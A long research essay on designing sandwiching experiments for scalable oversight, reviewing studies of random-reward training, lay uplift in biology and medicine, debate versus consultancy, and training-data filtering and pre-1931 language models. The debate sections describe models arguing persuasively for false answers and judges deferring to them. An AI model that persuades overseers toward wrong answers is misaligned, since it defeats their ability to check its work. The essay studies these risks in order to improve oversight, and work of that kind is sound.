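The mid-training checkpoint had the larger mean gain with either set of answers, so answer quality cannot be the whole explanation. But only one of the six planned statistical tests was significant after correction. It showed that, with the pretraining answers, the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more, counting both rises and falls, but not that this checkpoint improved more often.

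The scoring program could also mark correct answers wrong, because some models answered the problem and then invented another one, and the program could take its number from the invented problem. When the researchers ignored everything after the first answer, the pretraining checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, so it could already solve many problems that it had appeared to fail. The mid-training checkpoint still improved under this rule, from 14.5% to about 39% on average, so better formatting is unlikely to explain all of its gain.

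### Memorised answers and dormant skill

Mao and colleagues' results bear more directly on the argument about expert text than the MATH-500 results do. Their arithmetic problems were new, but the mid-training text included worked solutions to many problems of the same kind. The model could have learned a method from that text and applied it to new numbers, just as a medical model could apply textbook pharmacology to a new patient. But the experiment doesn't show that the worked solutions caused the gains, because the rest of the text and the training schedule changed at the same time.

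In a further test, the researchers replaced the training problems with random strings of words and symbols. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, half of the 32 runs changed by more than ten points. The best run rose from about 20% to 68.5%, but the average fell by three points. When they removed the instruction, no run changed by more than ten points. An instruction in a familiar format can therefore cause large changes even without a real problem to solve, although these changes are often for the worse.

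A task with invented facts shows how misleading the best run can be. The model read statements about made-up people and cities, then answered questions such as where someone's teacher lives. No training document could have contained the answers. In early mid-training, the best of the eight coin-toss runs rose from 55% to 81%, but the average fell to about 18%. Coin tosses lowered the average score at all four mid-training checkpoints tested on this task.

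None of these experiments had a human overseer, and the models were small and are now dated. They show that a model can improve under supervision that contains no information about the right answers, though not that this happened in any sandwiching experiment. Improvement alone is therefore not evidence that the supervision was good. Correct rewards also did much better than rewards assigned by coin toss wherever the problems were new, so the content of the feedback can matter a great deal.

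Feedback in conversation might work differently from feedback in training, since it changes only the text in the model's prompt. *TR-ICRL* (2026) tested this kind of feedback by telling a Qwen model, within the prompt, whether its previous attempts had earned a reward. Messages that conflicted with the correct answers worked less well than messages based on the model's most common answer, but they still beat the plain baseline. The model usually kept its answers to easy questions whatever the feedback, but on hard questions, where it was usually wrong, being told so led it to reconsider. An overseer who doubted every answer might therefore improve a model's results without being able to recognise a mistake.

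### Controls for a sandwiching experiment

Three comparisons would separate these effects from real oversight.

| Control | What happens | What it suggests if the score matches the real method's |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | The model answers without an overseer | The overseers added nothing |
| Random feedback | The model receives verdicts that have no connection to its answers | The overseers' judgements did not matter |
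| Wrong procedure | The overseers do equally long work, but use a bad rule to decide what to accept | The rule for catching errors did not matter |

The always-accept condition should give the model as many attempts as it gets with an overseer. If participants ask about twenty questions for each item, the model alone should answer each item about twenty times and submit its most common answer. The researchers should also give it the best prompt they can find without looking at the test answers.

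Researchers can use random feedback as a placebo. If overseers train the model, researchers can shuffle the overseers' verdicts, as in the design that varies both the supervision and the source of expertise. They should repeat the training several times, decide in advance when to stop, and report every run. If participants instead talk with the model, researchers could replace a participant's reactions, such as "that seems right" or "I doubt that", with reactions from someone else's conversation about another question. They would keep the participant's questions, because a well-phrased question may help even if the participant cannot judge the answer.

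Teaching a control group a wrong procedure tests whether the method that participants learn makes a difference. In the 2022 experiment, participants reset the conversation between questions and looked for contradictions. One control group could ask the same questions but accept the option with the longest explanation. Another could accept the option on which the model contradicted itself most. If consistency is a sign of truth, the second group should do worse than people who accept every answer the model gives. Neither the participants nor the experts who score the answers should know which procedure the researchers expect to work.

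A wrong procedure can still carry useful information, so it cannot replace the placebo. Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers helped partly because many of those answers were close to correct and the reasoning behind them was largely sound. Similarly, the longest explanation may be right more often than chance.

Suppose always accepting the model's answer scores 72%, random feedback 74%, choosing the longest explanation 77%, and the real method 80%. The real method beats always accepting by eight points, but people gain five of those points even with the wrong rule of choosing the longest explanation. Looking for contradictions, the part of the method that might carry over to a more capable system, adds only three. With 400 independent answers per condition, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions is about six points. Reducing it to three would take roughly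 1,500 answers per condition.

Before the experiment, researchers can also run the fragment test on every question and drop any that the model completes from memory. This removes some memorised answers but not dormant skill, so they still need the random-feedback condition.

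## Human studies that differ in where the expertise comes from

Placebo and always-accept conditions do not show whether expert text made the overseers' work easier. In studies with human participants, the source of the expertise has so far differed only between research teams. One team used questions answered in the biology literature, another used manual laboratory work, and several gave the model or expert a story hidden from the participants. Comparing these studies is a poor substitute for comparing two matched models, because the tasks, participants and models also differ.

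### Questions that the literature answers

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared biology novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. All the work took place on a computer ("in silico"). The 57 participants worked on eight sets of problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between the two conditions. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically each did one task in one condition. Participants with access to models could compare answers from several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

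The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers with and without models. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%.

Four of the problem sets had expert scores, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The novices scored 41% against the experts' 31% on one of those three, and 25% against 33% on the set where the experts did better. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues or AI models, so their scores are not the best that experts could reach.

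The models often did better still without the novices. On two of the sets, models alone scored 49% and 61%, compared with 25% and 42% for novices who used them. Many participants would therefore have scored higher by accepting a good model's answers. The main exception was a set on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. This is weak evidence that the novices added something, because a few participants had found questions from that set posted online in full and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

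The novices without models had access to much of the same literature through the internet, but answered only about one question in twenty correctly. Access to the experts' writing was not enough because they also had to find the relevant part, understand it and apply it. The models could do much of this for the novices who had them.

On one task, the researchers gave participants in both groups the published paper on which the task was based, and using models gave no advantage. Participants scored 58% without models and 53% with them, a difference that chance could explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. We would expect this result if the models helped on the other tasks largely by finding and passing on what experts had written. But this is a single task, the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants'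 instructions, and some models refused to help with it.

### Practical skill in a laboratory

Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory with 153 people who had little or no experience of such work. They assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

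The participants received safety training, a four-hour introduction to using AI models and a short statement of what each task should achieve. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to work out for themselves which materials and equipment they needed. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed a sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). On one of the tasks, growing cells and keeping them alive, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). It passed the threshold when the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% with models, 62.5% without). People with models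 also completed this task about six days sooner.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with access to models came to think less of the models' help, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Other explanations for the contrast

Together, the results of the two biology studies are what we would expect if models help novices mainly by passing on what experts have written. Access to models quadrupled the novices' odds of answering questions that the literature covers, but it brought no measurable gain on a sequence of tasks that also required practical skill.

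Other differences between the studies could also produce this result. Participants answering questions on a screen can copy the model's answer, while those in the laboratory have to produce a physical sample, which they may contaminate even with perfect instructions. The laboratory work also took weeks, and one failed step could delay all the later ones. The models overlapped but were not the same, because the laboratory participants received new releases during the trial and used versions without the usual safety filters.

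So few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect, and if they had tripled the odds, a 73% chance. The researchers had planned for about 19% of people to finish without models and 40% with them. People with models got further on average, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

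The results of the individual tasks also fit the argument badly. Specialists had expected novices to find growing cells difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but models helped most on that task, where they gave participants usable step-by-step instructions. They helped less on a task that required analysing data and choosing exact materials, more because they often made mistakes than because written sources were lacking. A great deal of laboratory knowledge is in manuals, so laboratory work is not a pure example of unwritten knowledge.

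### Health advice from models that know the answer

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested something close to Cotra's health-advice example with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten short scenarios as though the symptoms were their own, then chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had in mind. Three groups consulted a model (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

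| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People assigned a model did no better at choosing a level of care than the fourth group, which had no assigned model. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the fourth group.

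The right answer got lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% when they received the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the person began with an incomplete description of their symptoms, and only seven of those people added more later. A doctor would have asked for the missing details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

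Second, people often failed to adopt the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were right, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The models' advice also depended on small differences in wording. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one reply recommended lying down in a dark room and the other recommended emergency care. A person who asks only once can't see that the advice varies.

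The doctors invented the scenarios for the study, so no model could have memorised them. But they chose common conditions and started from published clinical summaries, so the models had learned the relevant medicine from expert text. Premise 1 therefore holds here, yet laypeople still could not get that expertise from the models. This supports the defenders of sandwiching on one point, because a method that let laypeople get reliable medical advice from these models would achieve something that ordinary use does not. The study does not test premise 2, because it includes no comparison with medical knowledge that nobody has written down.

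These participants were not overseers in Cotra's sense either. They received £2.25 each, and nobody taught them a way to check the model or asked them to look for one. One participant did invent a method, holding back a symptom and later using it to test the conditions the model had suggested. The models are also from 2024, and a newer one might ask about symptoms that participants left out.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and the scenarios that were easy for them differed from those that were easy for people. Researchers who replace human overseers with models, as many have since 2022, may therefore overestimate how well people would do.

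### Overseers' undue trust in models

Recchia and colleagues tested whether more time and better sources help people judge a model's answers. Their 106 participants each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers. Participants first gave their own estimate and then saw an answer from a version of GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, before giving a final estimate. Half also received a list of points to check that the same model had written.

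GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants who received the list finished with 73%, and those who did not finished with 74%. After 16 hours of research, they did about as well as if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

The non-experts' research increased their confidence in the model's answer even when the answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the reader would recognise one, and these readers often would not have recognised one. The checklists gave limited help, as experts thought only 39% of the points on them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

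The novices in the biology study were overconfident too. Those with models were right about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain. Those without models were right only about 35% of the time at the same level of confidence, so using a model did not create the overconfidence.

The transcripts of the 2022 experiment led Recchia and colleagues to suspect deference. In them, MMLU participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they were most accurate when they sent none. People may have asked more about harder questions, so this doesn't show that questioning the model did harm, but it doesn't suggest that cross-examination worked either. On QuALITY, where participants had no prior knowledge of the stories, the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy.

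Undue trust in a model makes the effect of expert text harder to notice. A model is usually right about a subject that experts have covered thoroughly, so an overseer who trusts it too much will still score well. The same overseer would do badly with a model that is often wrong about a subject nobody has covered, but an experiment on textbook medicine or law would not reveal this.

### Hiding a story from the judge

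Researchers can also give the model an advantage by showing it a document that the overseer cannot see. The answer then depends on the document rather than on what the model learned in pretraining. Most studies of this kind have tested debate, in which two experts argue for opposite answers and the overseer, called the judge, decides between them.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the collection also used in the 2022 experiment. The experts stood in for future AI systems, and most were university students with experience of competitive debating. They had read the story, while the judges saw only their arguments and short passages that the software highlighted as genuine quotations. For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half of the time, an arrangement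 the researchers call consultancy.

In 91% of the debates, the judges began with little idea which answer was right, giving each a probability between 45% and 55%. They were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a consultancy, although the debates showed them only 3.5% of the story on average. When GPT-4 took the experts' place, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less of the story than people did, often repeated itself, and was bad at defending a false answer.

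*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found an advantage with models as debaters. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 drafts and a second model picked the most persuasive one.

| Study | Who argued | Judges | Judges without help, % correct | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Near 50 (from their starting estimates) | 74 | 84 |
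| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Near 50 (from their starting estimates) | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | A model | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Human judges who could ask the debaters questions did no better than judges who only read the finished debate. Selecting more persuasive drafts made model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where the selection helped the expert more when it was defending a false answer. Someone who questions a single model, as the participants did in 2022, may therefore become less accurate as models become more persuasive, at least if something leads the model to defend false answers.

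These results are evidence against the strongest version of premise 2. Judges can extract an answer that they could not have known and that the debaters need not have learned in pretraining.

### Whether the models had already read the stories

The stories are in the public domain and free on Project Gutenberg, an online library. Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 was probably trained on them. This is harmless when GPT-4 debates, because debaters receive the full story anyway, but a model acting as judge might have memorized the plot.

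Khan and colleagues checked for this by having the model judge answer without seeing the story or a debate. It scored 48%, no better than guessing between two answers, so it was not recalling the answers unaided. A passage quoted in a debate could still have prompted it to recall the rest of the story. Unpublished stories written for the experiment would remove this doubt.

Even if the hidden stories were new, the debater would still have in its prompt a text that a person wrote for ordinary readers. The model would not have to put an unwritten discovery into words, because the author would already have done so. Its skill at arguing about fiction also comes from pretraining, which includes many reviews and student essays. Hiding a document therefore keeps the judge's success from depending on published answers, but it doesn't show whether knowledge that nobody has written down would be equally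 easy to draw out.

### Lacking information and lacking expertise

The judges in these studies lacked information, and could have answered the questions if they had read the story. For people who lack expertise, access to the source is not enough. The biology novices working without models could search the literature but still got about 5% right, and people who spent 20 minutes researching each legal or surgical question did no better than GPT-4.

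Suppose a patient's medical record is hidden from a lay judge, and two models disagree about whether the patient takes warfarin. A genuine quotation from the prescription settles the question, and anyone can understand it. Now suppose the models disagree about whether a change in the patient's blood tests means the dose has become dangerous. Both can quote the test results accurately, but the judge still won't know which model is right.

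Checked quotations accounted for much of the benefit of the story debates. When Khan and colleagues reran the debates without them, the model judge became less accurate because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was more accurate when debaters could use only quotations than when they could also make their own arguments. The main benefit may therefore have come from evidence that the judge knew to be real, and the debaters' arguments seem to have made the wrong answer more convincing.

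Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can offer evidence of this kind. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story, and the judge would have no way to tell. They add that a model may know things from its training that it cannot easily cite and that no tool can easily check. The lay overseer in a sandwiching experiment has to draw out this kind of knowledge.

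A defender of these studies could argue that some of what future systems know will come with evidence people can check. If a system found a new drug interaction in hospital records, it could cite particular patients, and the overseer could confirm that it had quoted their records accurately. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rely on trusted sources and experimental data in this way. But a pattern across a million records is not visible in any one of them, so the overseer could confirm every quotation and still not know whether the interaction was real or whether the patients had something else in common.

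### Debate without a hidden document

If the judge can see everything that the debaters see, any advantage the debaters have must come from greater knowledge or skill. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used nine sets of questions to run some debates like this and others in which the judge lacked information that the debaters had. They argue that experiments should not rely on missing information alone, because people will also differ from superhuman systems in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. The debater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and all the judges were models, most of them weaker than it.

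When the researchers hid an article from the judges, debate helped every judge except the weakest. Judges who read the article still did better than judges who followed a debate about it. On mathematics, science and logic questions, which had no hidden article, the two intermediate judges gained little or nothing from debate, and the weakest judge did better answering alone.

The failed debates show that a judge can have the information but lack the skill to use it. The researchers examined 12 logic puzzles on which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer, and they traced 11 of the failures to logical errors by the judge. In many of these debates, the judge had read the losing side's correct explanation of the flaw in the winning argument but failed to use it.

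When a single adviser chose which answer to defend, the model judges also tended to accept that answer whether or not it was correct. When an opponent argued against the adviser, the judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its correct ones.

None of those judges were people, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 human judges, without hiding a document from them. The debates were about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

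Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance. The two groups started ten points apart, so comparing their gains exaggerates the benefit of debate, and the nine-point difference between their final scores is a fairer estimate. The debate group's 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Judges who were more confident after a debate also tended to be right more often, which is a better sign than the biology novices' overconfidence.

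The results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that might be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 could answer about 85% of the questions before any debate, because the developments were real and people had written about them. The debaters' advantage over the human judges therefore came from published knowledge, as it did in the 2022 experiment. Carro and colleagues gave their judges a real gap in expertise to overcome, which the story debates lacked, but this reintroduced the influence of expert text. To avoid both problems, researchers would need a subject on which the model has expertise that nobody has published, and on which the judges would still be lost even if they could read everything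 the model had seen.

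## Training models without the expert text

Researchers could test for this confound by keeping the published expertise out of a model's training data. If laypeople could get advice about warfarin from this model that was as reliable as an ordinary model's, their method of getting it would not depend on what doctors had written.

The main difficulty is that a model trained without any pharmacology text usually knows no pharmacology, so its overseers would do badly however well they questioned it. Their failure would show only that models learn from their training text. The control works only if the model learns pharmacology some other way.

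The model could train on raw data, such as hospital records that list each patient's medicines and whether the patient bled. It could also train on a simulator that reports the outcome of each treatment it proposes. Or the overseers could supply the relevant material during the conversation. This last option is the cheapest, but the material would have to be something like a table of blood test results, because a leaflet pasted into the prompt is still expert text.

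### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the training data. They wanted to release models that people could not easily turn to harmful uses, so they removed biology text that could help someone do harm.

Their filter had two stages. A language model first compiled a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

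The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they had to answer without a list of options. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer. Their ignorance withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, and training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not change it. In a sandwiching experiment, researchers could therefore fine-tune such a model for conversation without much risk of restoring the removed knowledge. They would need to, because O'Brien and colleagues' models had no training in following instructions.

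The filtered models could still read scientific text and use the removed information when the prompt included it. The researchers had a Claude model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, and both filtered and unfiltered models answered them well when given the abstract. In principle, then, a filtered model could work from material supplied during the experiment. But the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the same abstract, so an overseer who could see it would not need the model. An overseer who could not see it would be in the same position as the judges in the hidden-story debates.

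### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from the training data while keeping biology. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. If a document about growing sweet potatoes contains one sentence about vaccines, a token filter can remove that sentence and keep the rest, while a document filter has to keep the sentence or discard the whole document.

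The researchers found medical tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often describe in words. They collected 600 features related to medicine from one of Google's Gemma models. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", rather than just the last word. Running this procedure on the entire training set would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used its labels to train a small classifier to label the rest.

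The medical tokens were then handled in one of two ways. In the milder version, the model could still see them but did not learn to predict them. In the stricter version, a blank marker replaced them.

With the stricter version, a 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computation. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one wrote, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and equally well in other subjects.

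The gap between 7,000 and 30 suggests that a weak filter could undermine a sandwiching control, because a model that has lost most of its medical text may still retain enough medical knowledge for an overseer to draw on. Rathi and Radford also found that even a small rise in the share of mislabelled tokens made a good filter noticeably worse. Researchers should therefore test how much knowledge of the subject the filtered model retains rather than assume that the filter caught everything.

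The same study reports that filtered models "can still be aligned" in the removed subject, meaning that they can learn to refuse questions about it. After training on examples, the models with blanked-out tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but refused other questions no more often. Models trained on filtered documents did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

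This result is weaker than a sandwiching experiment needs, because overseers want good answers about medicine and a model that has only learned when to decline can't give them. To refuse, a model only has to detect that a question is unlike anything in its training text, which is roughly what Rathi and Radford think their models did. The same models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

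### What the filter would have to keep

Both filters select text by subject, so they would discard patients' own observations along with experts' explanations, and the control needs to keep the observations. A classifier might learn to separate the two from examples, but case reports would be hard to classify because a doctor typically describes what happened to one patient and then explains why.

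Even after a perfect filter for pharmacology, a model would still have read other expert writing, such as physics textbooks, law exams and marking schemes, and learned its formats and authoritative tone. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in few documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness. Researchers can therefore use a filtered model to test how much written pharmacology helps the overseers, but not how much expert writing as a whole helps them.

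Training two large models from scratch is expensive. According to Rathi and Radford, filtering has most of its effect early in training, and a developer could restore the removed text afterwards at reasonable cost. Researchers could therefore save money by training a single filtered model, copying it, and then training one copy on the textbooks and the other on the hospital records. Both copies would have the same command of English, unlike AlphaZero and a model trained on chess books.

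### A model that stops at 1930

Cutting the training data off at a date removes everything that experts wrote later, on every subject. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the date because American copyright on such works has expired. Warfarin and ibuprofen did not exist then, so text from that period contains no expert writing about them.

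Today's experts know a great deal that is missing from talkie's training text, which makes the model attractive for sandwiching. If talkie inferred something about a modern drug from raw data, that knowledge would not have come from its training text, and a pharmacist could still check the answer. Experimenters would need to take more care than usual with the overseers, because a layperson today knows things that no expert knew in 1930.

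Levine and colleagues also trained a model with the same architecture and amount of computation as talkie, but on modern web pages. The models' download page, Hugging Face's *talkie 13b*, offers this modern model for controlled comparisons. The modern model does better than talkie on most standard tests. Leaving out questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930 roughly halves the difference, and the two models do similarly well on basic language and arithmetic.

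Part of the remaining difference comes from bad scans. In a separate test, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on transcriptions made by people. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70%. The twins therefore differ in the quality of their text as well as its date.

To test talkie on later history, the team measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

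A test on Python, a programming language from the 1990s, shows how much ability a model lacks without the text. The researchers gave historical and modern models a few example programs and up to 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models did far worse, though larger ones did slightly better. Their correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Talkie would have almost no Python ability for a non-programmer overseer to elicit.

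### How later knowledge gets in

A historical model is a good control only if its training data stops at the cutoff. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through books catalogued with the wrong date, or through introductions and footnotes that later editors added.

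Modern influence also leaked into talkie through fine-tuning. Levine and colleagues first taught it to converse using etiquette manuals, cookery books and encyclopaedias of the period. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies and trained it towards the ones Claude preferred, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this training, the smaller version wrote in bulleted lists. In a sandwiching experiment, leaked style matters as much as leaked facts, because modern models learn how to explain things from modern expert text.

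Newer projects have tried to prevent this. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913. Every answer in its fine-tuning data uses only words from a passage of that period, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Modern models helped write and select some of the material but could not add modern words to the answers.

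*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) takes a lighter approach, using a modern model to discard examples containing facts that could go out of date. Luo and colleagues consider this sort of screening insufficient because examples that pass it can still contain modern habits of language.

They also compared several historical models on 1,744 questions about events between 1700 and 2025. Strict marking required the right year and some correct information not in the question, while lenient marking did not require the year.

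| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict % | Earlier events, lenient % | Later events, strict % | Later events, lenient % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie before fine-tuning | 1930 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| talkie after fine-tuning | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, larger fine-tuning set | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The leaks are small. Talkie's 0.9% is about nine events out of 1,025. But a model that recalls few events from before its cutoff would also recall few leaked ones, so the weaker models' low figures are poor evidence that little leaked. Talkie's rate tripled with fine-tuning, while its recall of earlier events rose sixfold. Much of this was probably because the model had learned to answer questions, which drew out knowledge it already had.

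Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that began before 1913. The library catalogue dated each journal by its first issue, so the filter let later volumes through. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that leaks can also be indirect, since a model can learn an outcome from text written afterwards even if that text never contains the test question. Researchers running a sandwiching control should therefore look for leaks in the subject they plan to test, because average leakage over three centuries of history can be low even if one medical journal slipped in.

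### Choosing a pair of historical models

Talkie and its twin differ in competence, and talkie is weak by modern standards. Luo and colleagues found that talkie scored 49.8% on a test of everyday common sense, while GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters, scored 48.8%.

When the researchers rewrote part of this test in the prose of an earlier period, changing "baking cookies" to "baking biscuits at the hearth", GPT-2 XL's score fell from 48.2% to 41.2% and TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. A participant who writes modern English might therefore get worse answers from a historical model because of the wording alone, and researchers could mistake this for evidence that unwritten knowledge is hard to draw out.

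Models with closer cutoffs would avoid much of this. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, lists several such families. Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT has one for every year from 1999 to 2024. Two consecutive models in a yearly series would write almost the same English and differ mainly in one year of training text. Researchers could pick a subject that experts first explained in that year, then give the earlier model the raw measurements behind the explanation.

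The closest match in competence so far is in programming. A developer fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 worked examples of an AI agent repairing software. According to Hugging Face's *talkie-1930-coder*, the fine-tuned model solved 4.48% of 446 real software problems, or about 20 per run. Featherless' *talkie-web-coder* (2026) reports 5.75% for the modern twin after the same amount of fine-tuning. The spread between runs was 0.69 points for talkie and 1.04 for the twin, so the two scores are close. They are close even though the twin's pretraining data included code throughout and talkie's included none.

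Fine-tuning can thus give a model an ability that the original text did not supply. But the worked examples themselves show expertise in use. *mini-coder*, a related project, produced 400,000 examples of this kind with a modern Qwen model that specialises in code, and the talkie examples may have a similar origin. Talkie therefore learned to program from an expert's demonstrations, if not from explanations. Its success rate of 5% also still leaves very little for a layperson to oversee.

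### Rare and invented subjects

Researchers can also choose a subject about which little text exists, instead of removing text. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had experts check, sentence by sentence, model-written answers to questions about Lojban, and then asked other models to find the errors. OpenAI's o3 explained the errors about as well as a human expert, both scoring roughly 87%. All the other models, which date from 2024 and 2025, did clearly worse than the expert. On surgery, which has a vast literature, the models' scores were much closer to each other and to the clinicians' scores.

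This is a difference in ability and does not show that Lojban is harder to oversee. To show that, researchers would need a model equally good at both subjects. O3 performed nearly as well as the experts in both, so it would have been a reasonable choice for comparing how well laypeople draw out its ability in each.

*FindTheFlaws* does not report how much Lojban was in the models' training data. Researchers could estimate the amount by searching an open training set, such as the one used to train the OLMo models. Even if they found very little, Lojban would not be an example of unwritten knowledge. It is a constructed language with a public grammar and dictionaries, so the little text that exists explains its rules unusually well.

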